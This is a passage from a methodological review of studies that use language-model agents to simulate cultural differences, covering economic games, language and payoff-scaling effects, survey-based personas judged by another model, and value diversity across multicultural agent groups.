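| Society | People: all offers rejected | Agent: low offers rejected | Agent: agreed to offer 50% | Agent: agreed to offer 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 24% | 77% | 40% | 65% |
| Machiguenga | 5% | 54% | 56% | 75% |
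| Orma | 4% | 72% | 42% | 63% |
| Tsimané | 0% | 68% | 30% | 38% |
| Aché | 0% | 73% | 29% | 51% |

The clearest success is that the Hadza agent rejected the most low offers, as the real Hadza did. But the Aché agent rejected nearly as many, although the real Aché players rejected no offers. According to the paper's text, the Hadza agent's rejection rate was significantly higher than the Tsimané and Machiguenga agents' rates, but the pairwise tests support only the comparison with the Machiguenga agent.

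As proposers, the agents were too generous and too similar to one another. Real Aché most often offered half and real Machiguenga 15 per cent, yet the Machiguenga agent was the most willing of the agents to offer 60 per cent. The average offer that each agent agreed to make was between 54 and 58 per cent for all five societies. The agents differed mainly in how often they agreed to make an offer of any size.

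González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the high rejection rates may reflect recent changes in these societies, since the web pages are newer than the fieldwork and people who trade more in markets tend to reject more low offers. This is possible, but changing markets do not explain why the five agents refused an offer of the whole $10 about a third of the time. Building the profiles only from texts written before the original experiments could test the idea.

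The statistical tests also don't establish that culture explains the differences between agents. Each society had one profile, and the 100 repetitions measure GPT-3.5's randomness, not variation among the Hadza. A significant difference between two agents shows only that GPT-3.5 answered differently when given different profiles. To attribute the difference to culture, researchers would need several independently written profiles of each society, and the answers would have to differ more between societies than between profiles of the same society.

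### Is the model remembering the experiment?

If the agents had matched the human data closely, it might have been because the results were in the model's training data. Henrich and colleagues' findings have been in print since 2001, and many books and articles describe them. The web search used to build the profiles could also have returned pages about the games.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers usually check a model against a known experiment so that they can trust it on an unknown one. If only the known experiment is in the training data, success on it will overstate how well the model does on the unknown one. Few researchers check for this. Of 53 studies in a review the paper cites, only one compared a model's predictions with people's on new scenarios.

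The synthetic agents' ultimatum offers were far from the published ones, so they clearly did not come from recall. Recall might still explain the Hadza agent's high rejection rate, since a model could have retained the general point that the Hadza reject low offers but not the numbers. Recall is also possible in the experiments by Huynh and colleagues, who told the agents in the prompt that they were in a "public goods game". Contributions began at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and then fell, which is also the textbook pattern in people.

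One solution is to use a model whose training data are public, or an experiment run after the model's training ended. Another solution works even if the model has memorised some experiments. Researchers define a complete set of scenarios, such as every combination of group size, stake and multiplication factor within certain limits, then pick some at random and run those with both people and the model. Because the sample is random, the model's accuracy on it is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole set, though not on games outside it.

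To separate the effect of a society's name from that of its cultural profile, researchers could keep the Hadza profile but replace "Hadza" with an invented name, and also try the name without the profile. If the match with human data depends on the name, the model is drawing on its training data about the Hadza, which may include the published results. The Yanomami allow a better test because González Bonorino and colleagues found no published experiments with them. The researchers propose running the agents before doing fieldwork in such a society, so that the agents' answers would be predictions.

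Even if a model did not recall its answers, they may not be valid. Hullman and colleagues show that a comparison between groups is wrong whenever the model's errors differ between the groups. If people in one society offer 40 per cent and people in another offer 25 per cent, and the model overshoots by 15 points for the first and 30 for the second, it will predict 55 per cent for both and miss the difference. Models can also produce differences that people don't show. In a test on 156 published experiments, models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

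### Language as a stand-in for culture

Researchers can change the language of the prompt instead of writing a profile, and see whether the agents play differently. In the experiments below, the agents interact, so each one's choices affect the others' payoffs and later decisions.

Huynh and colleagues had groups of three copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o or Mistral Large play the public goods game for ten rounds, in English or Vietnamese. After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done. In both languages, the agents contributed more when the multiplication factor was higher. Contributions tended to start higher in English and to fall faster in Vietnamese.

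This gap varied with the model and its personality instruction. Agents told to be selfish contributed at most about 2 per cent of the time in either language. Among agents told to be cooperative, the gap was largest for GPT-4o, at 29 percentage points, while Mistral contributed almost equally in both languages. The paper's conclusion that English produced substantially more cooperation "across all models" is therefore too strong. The averages also rest on only six to ten games per model in each setting. Each game contains 30 choices, but they are not independent, because one early refusal can discourage the other two players.

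Huynh and colleagues suggest that prompts in different languages activate different cultural norms, but their analysis of a two-player game shows how easily such explanations can be wrong. According to the main text, models prompted in Arabic and Vietnamese were the most likely to always defect, that is, never cooperate. An appendix reports that defection was most common in English and unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese, and it attributes the difference to individualist and collectivist norms. The two accounts contradict each other on Vietnamese, yet the paper offers a cultural interpretation of each.

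### Changing the numbers

In a larger experiment, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of language with the effect of scaling the payoffs, which should not matter. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives a penalty of 2, and if both defect, each receives 6. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the other player 10. Defecting gives a player the lower penalty whatever the other player does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

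Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard game theory, this changes only the units, so a player who cares only about the penalties should behave the same. Five models, each playing against a copy of itself, completed 10,000 ten-round games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Depending on the factor, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 37 to 45 per cent of its choices, and Grok 4.20 in 27 to 91 per cent. Every model was about twice as sensitive to the factor in some languages as in others, and the models did not all cooperate most in the same language.

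This is a problem for cultural experiments that convert money into local currency. Ten dollars is roughly 250,000 Vietnamese dong. An experimenter who translated the text and converted the currency could find a difference in cooperation that came entirely from the larger numbers.

The Arabic and Chinese translations also contained an error. They presented the payoffs as penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward. An agent that took this to mean the largest number would cooperate whatever its partner did, choosing 10 over 6 if its partner defected and 2 over 0 if its partner cooperated. Cooperation caused by the error could therefore be mistaken for a cultural preference. Han and colleagues kept the error so that their prompts would match earlier work. They treat the five languages as five different prompts and do not claim a cultural mechanism.

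Even simple personas had unexpected effects. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative", by 91 percentage points for Qwen3 235B. This may be partly because the prompt describes a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect is usually one who helps the police. But that would not explain why Claude and Gemini responded in the expected direction once the penalties were larger. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a cultural persona moves an agent in the intended direction.

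### Fishing in Japanese

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) predicted before testing that agents with Japanese instructions would cooperate more, because Japanese culture emphasises group harmony. They used GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took and then talk. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons, so the agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses.

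DeepSeek-V3 survived the full 12 months in both English and Japanese, GPT-4o survived 12 months in English and 11 in Japanese, and GPT-4o-mini survived one month in both. Curvo and colleagues conclude that the language made no significant difference.

Survival time was a poor measure for detecting one, however. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o already had the maximum score in English, so they could not improve. GPT-4o-mini could, but its English-prompted agents took 20 tons each in the first month and emptied the lake before they could talk. Other outcomes did change with Japanese instructions. The average catch per agent over the whole simulation fell from 119 to 86 tons for DeepSeek-V3 but rose from 71 to 87 for GPT-4o, and GPT-4o-mini's score for equality between agents fell from 100 to 54. These changes do not suggest greater harmony, and without published margins of error for the Japanese results,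 it is hard to know how much is due to chance.

Changing the story had a much larger effect on survival. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with household rubbish that the agents had to remove, but kept what they describe as the same mathematical structure. GPT-4o-mini and several other models that had failed at fishing now survived all 12 months. The agents also began to discuss taking turns, which they had not done with fish. If a cultural experiment changed the setting along with the language, for example from a shared lake to a shared kitchen, researchers could easily mistake this effect for a cultural one.

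### Separating culture from translation

A model could behave differently in two languages because it associates each language with its speakers' norms, because one translation is clearer than the other, or because it reasons less well in one of the languages. The simplest control is to use several independent translations and several English paraphrases. Suppose three Vietnamese versions produce cooperation rates of 35, 45 and 55 per cent, and three English versions produce 45, 55 and 65. The averages differ by 10 points, but versions in the same language differ by up to 20, so the result could easily be format dependence. Researchers should also check that the agents understand the game by asking them, in each language, to calculate what they would earn from each choice.

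A difference that persists across many translations may still not be cultural. To test this, researchers could vary the language and the setting separately, with some agents told in English that they live in Hanoi and others told in Vietnamese that they live in Boston. If Vietnamese text lowers cooperation because the model associates it with Vietnamese norms, naming Hanoi in an English prompt should probably lower it too. If only the language has an effect, the cause is more likely to be poor comprehension or some other feature of the text.

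Neither control shows that the agents resemble real people. Language is a crude guide to behaviour even among humans. In Herrmann and colleagues' games with punishment, average contributions were about 18 tokens in Boston and 14 in Melbourne, where people speak English, and about 10 in Muscat and 7 in Riyadh, where they speak Arabic. A prompt in English or Arabic does not specify which of these cities a model should imitate. None of the 16 cities in their study were in Vietnam or Japan, so a study of cultural alignment in Vietnamese or Japanese would first need to run the same game with people in those countries.

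## Conversations among agents given the values of real survey respondents

The experiments with games gave agents a profile or a translated prompt and measured their choices. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, examined an intermediate step, whether agents express the values they are given. They gave agents the values of real respondents to the World Values Survey, had them discuss public issues in pairs, and tested whether a reader could recover those values from what the agents wrote.

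### From respondent to persona

Atif and colleagues removed respondents with missing demographic data from the survey's seventh wave, then drew about 1,200 people at random from eight cultural regions: African-Islamic, Latin American, West and South Asian, Confucian, English-speaking, and Orthodox, Catholic and Protestant Europe. They used each person's answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map to rate that person high, medium or low on each of its two axes, giving nine possible combinations. Each agent received an individual's values rather than a country's average, which avoids the ecological fallacy.

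GPT-4o wrote a name and a biography of about 100 words for each respondent, with details such as age, religion, education and work. Each agent also received one of four communication styles at random. The styles combine high or low persuasiveness (how hard the agent tries to win others over) with high or low receptiveness (how readily it considers other views without demanding evidence).

For example, an invented respondent named Salma is 46 and owns a farm in rural Morocco. She is traditional on the first axis and medium on the second, which runs from survival to self-expression. A random draw gives her the style with high persuasiveness and low receptiveness.

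The software pairs Salma with someone from another cultural background in the same occupational group, perhaps a farm worker from Japan. They discuss a claim, posted in a social-media group for farmers, that limits on water use are essential in drought-prone regions. Before each message, the model playing Salma estimates her partner's position on both axes, rates his argument, decides whether to adapt, maintain or defend her stance, and considers whether to revise her values. It then writes a message of up to 30 words.

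The conversations averaged 9.6 turns. Atif and colleagues had planned for an average of 15 and do not explain the difference. If each message counts as a turn, Salma wrote about five messages per conversation, or at most 150 words.

Afterwards the model summarises her arguments, any change in her stance and the likely effect on her values. The summary goes into her memory, and her next prompt contains it along with her original persona. She might then discuss minimum crop prices with a Brazilian farmer. Each persona had about six conversations on average, all in English.

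Three models ran the simulation: GPT-4o (2024), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), and Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model. The GPT-4o run cost about $450 and the Gemini run about $100.

### Instantiation and retention

An agent instantiates its assigned values if it expresses them when it first enters the simulation. It retains them if they are still recognisable after repeated conversations. A survey given to a model before a simulation can test only instantiation, and only as expressed in the model's answers.

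To test both, Atif and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, as a judge. It read an agent's messages and chose one of five labels on each axis. On one axis, the labels were strongly traditional, leaning traditional, balanced, leaning secular and strongly secular. They measured instantiation from the first two conversations. Under their strict rule, a traditional persona passes only if the judge labels it strongly or leaning traditional. Their lenient rule also accepts "balanced".

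| Model | Failed at the outset, strict | Failed at the outset, lenient | Drifted later, strict | Drifted later, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 47.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4% | 52.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 67.9% | 62.9% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

More than half of the personas failed at the outset in every case except GPT-4o under the lenient rule. This is less bad than it sounds if a persona has to match on both axes. If matches on the two axes were independent, an agent that matched on each two-thirds of the time would match on both 44 per cent of the time, which is GPT-4o's pass rate under the strict rule.

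The drift figures are less reassuring than they look because they measure whether an agent's expressed values stayed the same, not whether it kept its assigned ones. A secular persona that argued from tradition in all six conversations would count as stable. Only 32.1 per cent of Gemma's personas passed the strict test at the outset. If all the personas that drifted were among those that passed, a fifth of those that passed would have lost their values.

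The comparison also makes drift hard to detect. Atif and colleagues compared the first two conversations with the whole history, which includes those two, and the judge gave both ratings in the same reply. The agents' prompt restated their assigned values at every turn and included a reminder that values are "deeply ingrained". Other set-ups have produced faster drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. The true drift in Atif and colleagues' simulation is therefore probably higher than the table suggests, though it would have to be many times higher to match the initial failures.

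### Which personas fail

A regression linked failure to communication style and to the assigned values in all three models. Personas with Salma's "persuasive" style had 5.0 times the odds of failure of those with the comparison style for GPT-4o, and 3.3 times for the other two models. If half of the comparison personas failed, odds five times as high would mean that 83 per cent of the persuasive ones did. Atif and colleagues assigned styles at random, so the difference can't be a side effect of persuasive personas having different values.

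The paper suggests that an instruction to persuade makes a model fall back on generic arguments. But the comparison style appears to be the one high on both traits, since the paper reports results for the other three. Personas low on both traits also had about twice the odds of failing with GPT-4o and Gemini. The two worse styles are both low in receptiveness. An agent that demands evidence before accepting any proposal may sound risk-averse, and the judge's instructions define risk aversion as a survival value.

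Earlier evidence on instructing agents to argue is mixed. *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) had GPT-3.5 agents with national personas either debate or collaborate. The abstract reports that debate instructions made agents less consistent, but in the results, agents claimed the wrong nationality about once in 200 messages when collaborating and far less often when debating.

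Personas with medium positions on an axis failed much more often than those at either end. For Gemini, the odds of failure for a survival persona were 0.035 times those for an otherwise similar persona, apparently one in the middle of the axis. At that ratio, if 70 per cent of medium personas failed, about 8 per cent of survival personas would.

Medium personas may fail more often partly because fewer labels count as a match for them. The paper does not specify how the pass rules apply to these personas, but presumably only "balanced" counts. A judge choosing among the five labels at random would then pass a medium persona 20 per cent of the time on each axis, and a persona at one end 40 per cent of the time under the strict rule. This would not explain why the judge usually placed medium personas on the survival side.

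Atif and colleagues also ran 82 personas with their values but no demographic details. Compared with the main experiment, the strict pass rate rose from 44.2 to 71 per cent for GPT-4o, from 44.6 to 68.3 per cent for Gemini, and from 32.1 to 39 per cent for Gemma. They conclude that demographic details can interfere with the assigned values. A model might, for example, base its answers on what it associates with "Moroccan farm owner" and give less weight to the one line in the prompt about her values.

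This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the demographic details. The researchers chose the 82 personas to cover the combinations of values evenly, while the main sample was random and contained many medium personas. Since medium personas fail most often, the smaller group would probably have done better even with its demographic details. Running the same 82 personas with and without the details would show their effect. With so few personas, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so Gemma's improvement could also be due to chance.

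### A population that changes without persuasion

The judge's final ratings describe a noticeably different population from the one that Atif and colleagues put in.

| Share of personas | Assigned | Final, GPT-4o | Final, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Final, Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional and survival | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Medium on both axes | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

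The most common change was the same as Salma's, from assigned values that were traditional and medium to traditional and survival-oriented ones. Between 12.8 and 21.2 per cent of all personas changed this way, depending on the model. Some rare combinations, such as secular and survival-oriented, also became more common, so the population did not simply converge on one type.

With Gemini, the traditional and survival group grew by 27 percentage points between the assigned and final values, but at most 3.9 per cent of personas drifted after their first two conversations. Nearly all of the change was present from the start, before the agents had much opportunity to influence one another. Comparing only the assigned and final values could therefore wrongly suggest that talking to people from other cultures makes farmers and students more concerned with security.

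The two distributions are also measured differently, since the assigned values come from ten survey answers and the final ones from a model's reading of short messages. The study doesn't show that the judge's "balanced" category corresponds to the survey's medium range. If the judge has a lower threshold than the survey for classifying someone as survival-oriented, the population would appear to change even if every agent expressed its assigned values perfectly.

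### How well can a reader infer values?

To test the judge, Atif and colleagues had two people from different cultural backgrounds rate 40 conversations. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement with the human ratings was 0.41 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.10 for GPT-5.2, the other candidate, so the choice of judge could greatly change the results. Gemini's agreement was 0.67 with one person and 0.35 with the other. Atif and colleagues do not report how well the two people agreed with each other, which would show how much agreement to expect from any judge.

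Other studies suggest that people often disagree on such tasks. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), annotators chose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. Two annotators picked the same value 62 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance, but the texts described situations written around particular values, unlike messages about irrigation.

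Longer texts don't necessarily improve agreement between raters. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) asked six experts to identify the main values in 12 two-hour interviews with people in China. The experts' alpha was 0.389. All four language models in the study identified security much more often than the experts did. Security is close in meaning to the survival end of the Inglehart-Welzel axis, so a similar bias in Gemini 3 Flash could account for some of the movement towards survival. None of the four was a Gemini model, so this would need to be tested separately.

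A judge that agreed perfectly with human readers could still be wrong about an agent's values, because the readers may all make the same mistake. A better control is to infer values from the conversations of real people who have also completed a survey. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) did this in *AI and My Values* with 20 people who chatted with an AI companion for a month. A language model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values. On a six-point scale, the model matched 30 per cent of the answers exactly and came within one point on 64 per cent. Random guessing would come within one point between a third and a half of the time.

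These people held their own values by definition, and they had written about 159 messages each, far more than Salma does in two conversations. If the model still often misjudged them, an agent that fails Atif and colleagues' test may still have taken on its values. The errors can also go in different directions. The model in Yun and colleagues' study tended to underestimate tradition, whereas Atif and colleagues' final population was heavily traditional. Researchers therefore need to measure a judge's bias on the kind of conversation they plan to have it judge.

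### Silence and staying on topic

Atif and colleagues' judge has to infer agents' values from conversations that may not reveal them. The survey places people partly by their views on God and abortion, which are unlikely to come up in a discussion of crop prices. Agents in the simulation can answer "unknown" when they estimate a partner's values, but the judge cannot, and its nearest label for an agent that reveals nothing is "balanced". Yun and colleagues' study had the same problem. One participant rated the security of his country at 5 out of 6, but the model predicted a 2 because he had never mentioned the subject.

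Suppose 100 agents have traditional personas. Forty argue from tradition, 25 argue against it and 35 don't address it. If the judge labels the silent ones "balanced", the pass rate is 40 per cent under the strict rule and 75 per cent under the lenient one. Of the 65 agents that revealed a position, 62 per cent expressed the right value, but neither pass rate shows this. A silent agent whose persona has a medium position would also pass, although it expressed no view on tradition.

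*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) uses a judge that avoids this. It first classifies whether a value is present in a text, and only then whether the text encourages it, discourages it or discusses it neutrally. Two human annotators agreed well on whether a value was present, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. The automated judge had a kappa of about 0.62 with human annotators.

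They also found that values such as power and achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its reply. An agent's assigned values may likewise figure in its reasoning without appearing in its messages. Atif and colleagues' agents wrote a short explanation before each message, so researchers could check the explanations for these values too.

Most failing agents, though, expressed something that the judge classified as a different value, rather than simply staying silent about their own. The lenient rule, which accepts "balanced" for personas at either end of an axis, lowered the failure rates by only 3 to 8 percentage points.

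That could happen to an agent that merely stayed on topic. The judge's instructions describe survival values as a concern with economic and physical security, stability and avoiding risk. Many of the 15 topics concern these things, including unemployment benefits, the retirement age and job losses from automation. If Salma writes that water limits could ruin small farms, the judge may well call her survival-oriented, but a farmer with strong self-expression values could write the same sentence. The choice of topics, the judge's bias and the models' own tendencies could all push the ratings towards survival, and the study cannot separate their effects.

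A few additional runs could distinguish between the possible explanations. If agents with no assigned values also came out as survival-oriented when discussing pensions, but not when discussing public art, the topic would be the main cause. Real survey respondents could also hold the same discussions under the same 30-word limit. If the judge recovered their values in 80 per cent of cases and the agents' in only 44 per cent, the problem would clearly lie with the agents. If it recovered both about equally often, the test would be too insensitive to show whether the agents had failed.

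### Checking the agents first

Failures matter for any experiment with groups, even if the true failure rate is well below half. If agents fail independently and pass at GPT-4o's strict rate of 44 per cent, both members of a pair would express their assigned values about 20 per cent of the time, and all five members of a group would do so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Researchers therefore can't attribute a group's result to a culture unless they first show that the agents express its values. Suppose groups with traditional personas share a budget more equally than groups with secular ones. If most of the "traditional" agents don't express traditional values, something else in their prompts must explain the difference, such as their occupations or the names of their countries. Finding no difference is just as ambiguous. Japanese instructions failed to make agents better at managing a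 fishery, which could mean that group harmony doesn't help or that the agents ignored it.

*ValueFlow* (2026) measures how a change in one agent's values spreads through a network of agents. Atif and colleagues point out that this method assumes the agents already have stable values.

Atif and colleagues compared the simulated conversations with human ones by what speakers did, such as agreeing, asking for facts or giving opinions. Gemini's agents varied in style about as much as people do, yet more than half of them had failed the initial check, so realistic conversation can't replace that check.

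Researchers can also question the agents directly. *SPASM* (2026) describes asking an agent fixed questions about its persona before every turn, in a separate call that does not become part of the conversation, and comparing its answers with those it gave at the start. Atif and colleagues' design would allow a stronger version, because each persona comes from a real person who answered about 290 survey questions. Researchers could ask the agent questions they did not use to build the persona and compare its answers with that person's own. This would avoid the problem of silence, but an agent can answer a questionnaire correctly and still behave differently.

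Baltaji and colleagues asked each agent a poll question in private and kept only the agents whose answers fitted the survey data for their country. The agents then discussed the question in groups of five. The first agent to speak often changed its position after learning only which nationalities were in the group. Researchers therefore need to check agents' values during the conversation as well as before it. They also need a baseline for ordinary inconsistency, since 14.5 per cent of the agents in unanimous groups gave a different private answer after a debate.

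Removing the agents that fail can also make the simulated society unrepresentative of the population from which the researchers drew it, even if all the remaining agents express their assigned values. In Atif and colleagues' simulation, personas with medium positions failed most often, so strict screening would leave mostly agents at the ends of the two axes. Replacing each rejected agent with another that has the same assigned values, and testing the replacement too, would keep the original mix.

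## Differences of value within a multicultural group of agents

Agents can each match their own country fairly well and still be too similar to one another. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether agents representing different cultures differ as much as those cultures do, a property they call value diversity. Shaoyang Xu also led the 2024 study that used the distance score on personas from 18 countries, and the new measure is built from the same formula.

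### The distance between agents

The alignment score uses the distance between a model's answers and a country's. Pairwise diversity uses the distance between two agents' answers:

pairwise diversity = average, over all pairs of agents, of (distance between their answers) / (largest possible distance)

Five agents form ten pairs. Xu and colleagues report the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

A diversity score means little without an alignment score, as the invented example with four questions shows. Country A answered (1, 4, 2, 3) and country B answered (3, 2, 3, 2), so the distance between them is √(4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 3.16 out of a possible 6, or 0.53. Two agents that both answer (2, 3, 2, 3) are 0 apart, yet their average alignment is about 0.72. If the agent for A instead gave B's answers and the agent for B gave A's, they would be 0.53 apart, exactly like the countries, but each would have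 an alignment of only 0.47.

Only very high alignment guarantees diversity. The distance between two agents can be smaller than the distance between their countries by at most the sum of the agents' errors. If the countries are 44 points apart on average, as in the main experiment, an average alignment of 90 guarantees a diversity of at least 24, while an average alignment of 78 or less does not guarantee any.

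The second measure, structural diversity, averages fewer distances. It uses only those in the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the agents with the shortest total length. Five agents need four links. If a third country, C, answers (1, 4, 2, 2), it is 0.17 from A and 0.50 from B. The average over all three pairs is 0.40, while the tree links only A to C and C to B, so its average is 0.33. Near-duplicates such as A and C lower structural diversity more than they lower the pairwise average.

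But the tree doesn't reflect how many agents are on each side of a divide. If five agents form two clusters of identical members, one edge joins the clusters and the other three have zero length. The score is therefore the same whether the agents split four to one or three to two, while pairwise diversity is 50% higher for the three-to-two split.

### Eighteen models and five cultures

In the main experiment, the five agents represented Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. A short prompt instructed each agent to answer as a respondent from its country, according to the typical values of that culture. The agents answered 223 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. All five agents in a group ran on the same backbone model, and Xu and colleagues tested 18 backbones. The agents did not interact, so this counts as direct questioning of single models in the two-by-two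 grid of methods. They were treated as a group only in the calculation.

For the human reference, they applied the same formulas to each country's most common answers. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Backbone | Released | Pairwise diversity | Structural diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 36.12 | 29.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 34.98 | 29.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 31.43 | 25.39 |
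| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 28.44 | 22.36 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 25.18 | 19.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 25.06 | 19.54 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 20.44 | 16.19 |
| Human reference | – | 44.07 | 39.37 |

All 18 groups were less diverse than the human reference, and newer models were not reliably more diverse than older ones. Structural diversity was 89 per cent of pairwise diversity for the countries but 77 to 87 per cent for the agents, so the agents were also less evenly spread.

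One likely cause is that a persona moves a model's answers only part of the way towards a country's position on the cultural map, as Abels and colleagues found. If every agent starts from the same default answers and moves the same fraction of the way to its country's position, the distances between agents shrink to that fraction of the real distances between countries. Under these assumptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents move 82 per cent of the way and Qwen2.5's move 46 per cent.

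However, the human figure may be too high a standard, because it is based on each country's most common answers, which can be opposites even when opinion hardly differs. If the most common answer on a ten-point scale were 1 in one country and 10 in another with similar opinions, two agents representing those countries that both answered 5 would lower the group's diversity, even though 5 might fairly summarize average opinion in each country.

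Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related mismatch in comparing a single answer from each agent with the most common answer of a large population. Asking each agent every question many times and taking its most common answer would make the two more comparable. It would also remove most of the random variation in the agents' answers, which counts as diversity in the published scores.

### How much of the diversity is random?

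To measure this variation, Xu and colleagues made all five agents Chinese and gave them the same backbone, so any differences between them came from chance. They report noise scores of 6.98 to 15.21 in the main text. Across the nine backbones in the appendix, the scores range from 4.57 to 15.21 for pairwise diversity and from 3.83 to 14.28 for structural diversity, so the 6.98 in the main text seems to come from the structural column.

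If random variation is independent of the cultural differences, the squares of the two distances add up, so subtracting 15 points of noise directly from a score of 36 would overcorrect. For example, a group that scores 30 with a noise score of 10 would have a diversity of √(30² − 10²), or 28.3, without the noise. Even if Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest noise score, its 36.12 would fall only to about 32.8. This assumes that agents from other cultures vary as much as the Chinese ones.

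Removing the noise would therefore widen the gap to the human reference by a few points at most. Removing it could matter more when comparing models with close scores, particularly because Xu and colleagues sampled the Qwen and Llama models at a temperature of 0.6 and the others at 1.0.

The check also shows why more diversity is not always better. Agents that picked answers at random would be about 53 points apart on four-point questions and 45 on ten-point ones, more than the human reference. A developer who tuned a system only for diversity could reach the human level by making the agents' answers less meaningful.

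### Does alignment come at the cost of diversity?

Xu and colleagues describe pairwise diversity and alignment as largely uncorrelated, with a correlation of −0.12 across the 18 groups. Grok 3's agents, for instance, were well aligned with their countries but similar to one another, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's were more diverse but less well aligned.

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.56 to 0.37. This makes a strong positive relationship unlikely, so researchers can't use alignment as a substitute for diversity. But the interval includes both no relationship and a fairly strong trade-off, in which better-aligned groups tend to be less diverse. Narrowing the interval to roughly 0.2 either way would take about 100 models. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats the 18 models as independent although they come from only six families.

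Three of the same researchers later found a much stronger relationship in *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026). They gave six small open-weight models personas based on individual survey respondents from 14 countries, and alignment and diversity correlated at −0.91 across the models. With only six models, the interval runs from about −0.99 to −0.37, so a correlation of around −0.5 would be compatible with both studies.

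The studies also measured alignment differently, which could explain part of the contrast. Zhang and colleagues used the soft score to compare each persona with one real person rather than with a country's most common answers. Because that score is lenient towards moderate answers, it favours models that give similar answers for every persona.

They then trained the six models further on the answers of 20 other respondents from each country. Alignment improved for every model, by as much as 11.9 points, but diversity fell from a range of 17.5–31.2 to below 11, compared with 37.9 for humans. One version of Gemma 2 gave nearly identical answers whatever the persona, with a diversity of 0.5. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models chose "Do not trust very much" every time, while 54 per cent of people chose "Trust somewhat".

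Part of this collapse may come from greedy decoding, which Zhang and colleagues used in all their tests. Suppose 55 per cent of people in one country and 70 per cent in another choose the same option. A model that had learned both figures correctly would still give that option every time for both countries. But the human figure of 37.9 comes from comparing individuals, who would often disagree even within one country. Sampling many answers from the trained models would show how much they still distinguish between countries. Even so, a developer who checked only the alignment score would have seen an improvement in all six.

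### Mixing models, cultures and group sizes

Agents in a real system may run on different models. Xu and colleagues evaluated all 18⁵, or about 1.89 million, ways of assigning the 18 backbone models to the five cultures. This took little compute because the agents answer independently, so every combination reuses the same 90 sets of answers.

The best mixed groups beat comparable single-backbone groups by 1.65 points on diversity or 1.51 on alignment. One combination gained 3.18 points on diversity and 1.21 on alignment. The most diverse mixture was still at least six points below the human reference.

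Some improvement was inevitable, because the mixtures include every single-backbone group and so the best mixture could not be worse than the best of those. Choosing the best of so many combinations also favours groups that scored well by chance, so the selected groups should be surveyed again before anyone relies on them. Part of the extra diversity may also come from differences between the models. If the Brazilian agent runs on Grok and the Chinese agent on Gemini, the distance between them includes any difference in how Grok and Gemini answer surveys. Giving five different backbones the same nationality would measure this, but the noise check used only one backbone at a time.

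To study how the choice of cultures affects scores, Xu and colleagues tested all 11,628 possible groups of five from 19 countries on three recent backbones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Most groups scored between 20 and 30, and the backbones' highest scores ranged from 29.2 to 35.5. The researchers conclude that choosing different cultures brings limited gains. But a ten-point spread is large compared with many differences between backbones, so researchers should compare models only on the same set of countries.

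They also varied the number of agents from 2 to 19. For each size, they compared the most diverse group of agents with the most diverse group of countries. The gap in diversity grew with group size, which they describe as an amplification of homogenisation. But each agent answers alone, so its answers don't depend on the size of the group. The comparison uses only the most distant pair of cultures at size two, but every pair at size 19. The result suggests that models separate a few very different countries fairly well and the remaining ones less well.

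### Seeing other agents' answers

In the next experiment, the agents did affect one another. Before answering each question again, every agent saw the other four agents' answers from the previous round, labelled by culture, and was told that it "may consider these answers". This is still direct questioning, but of an interacting group whose members exchanged no arguments.

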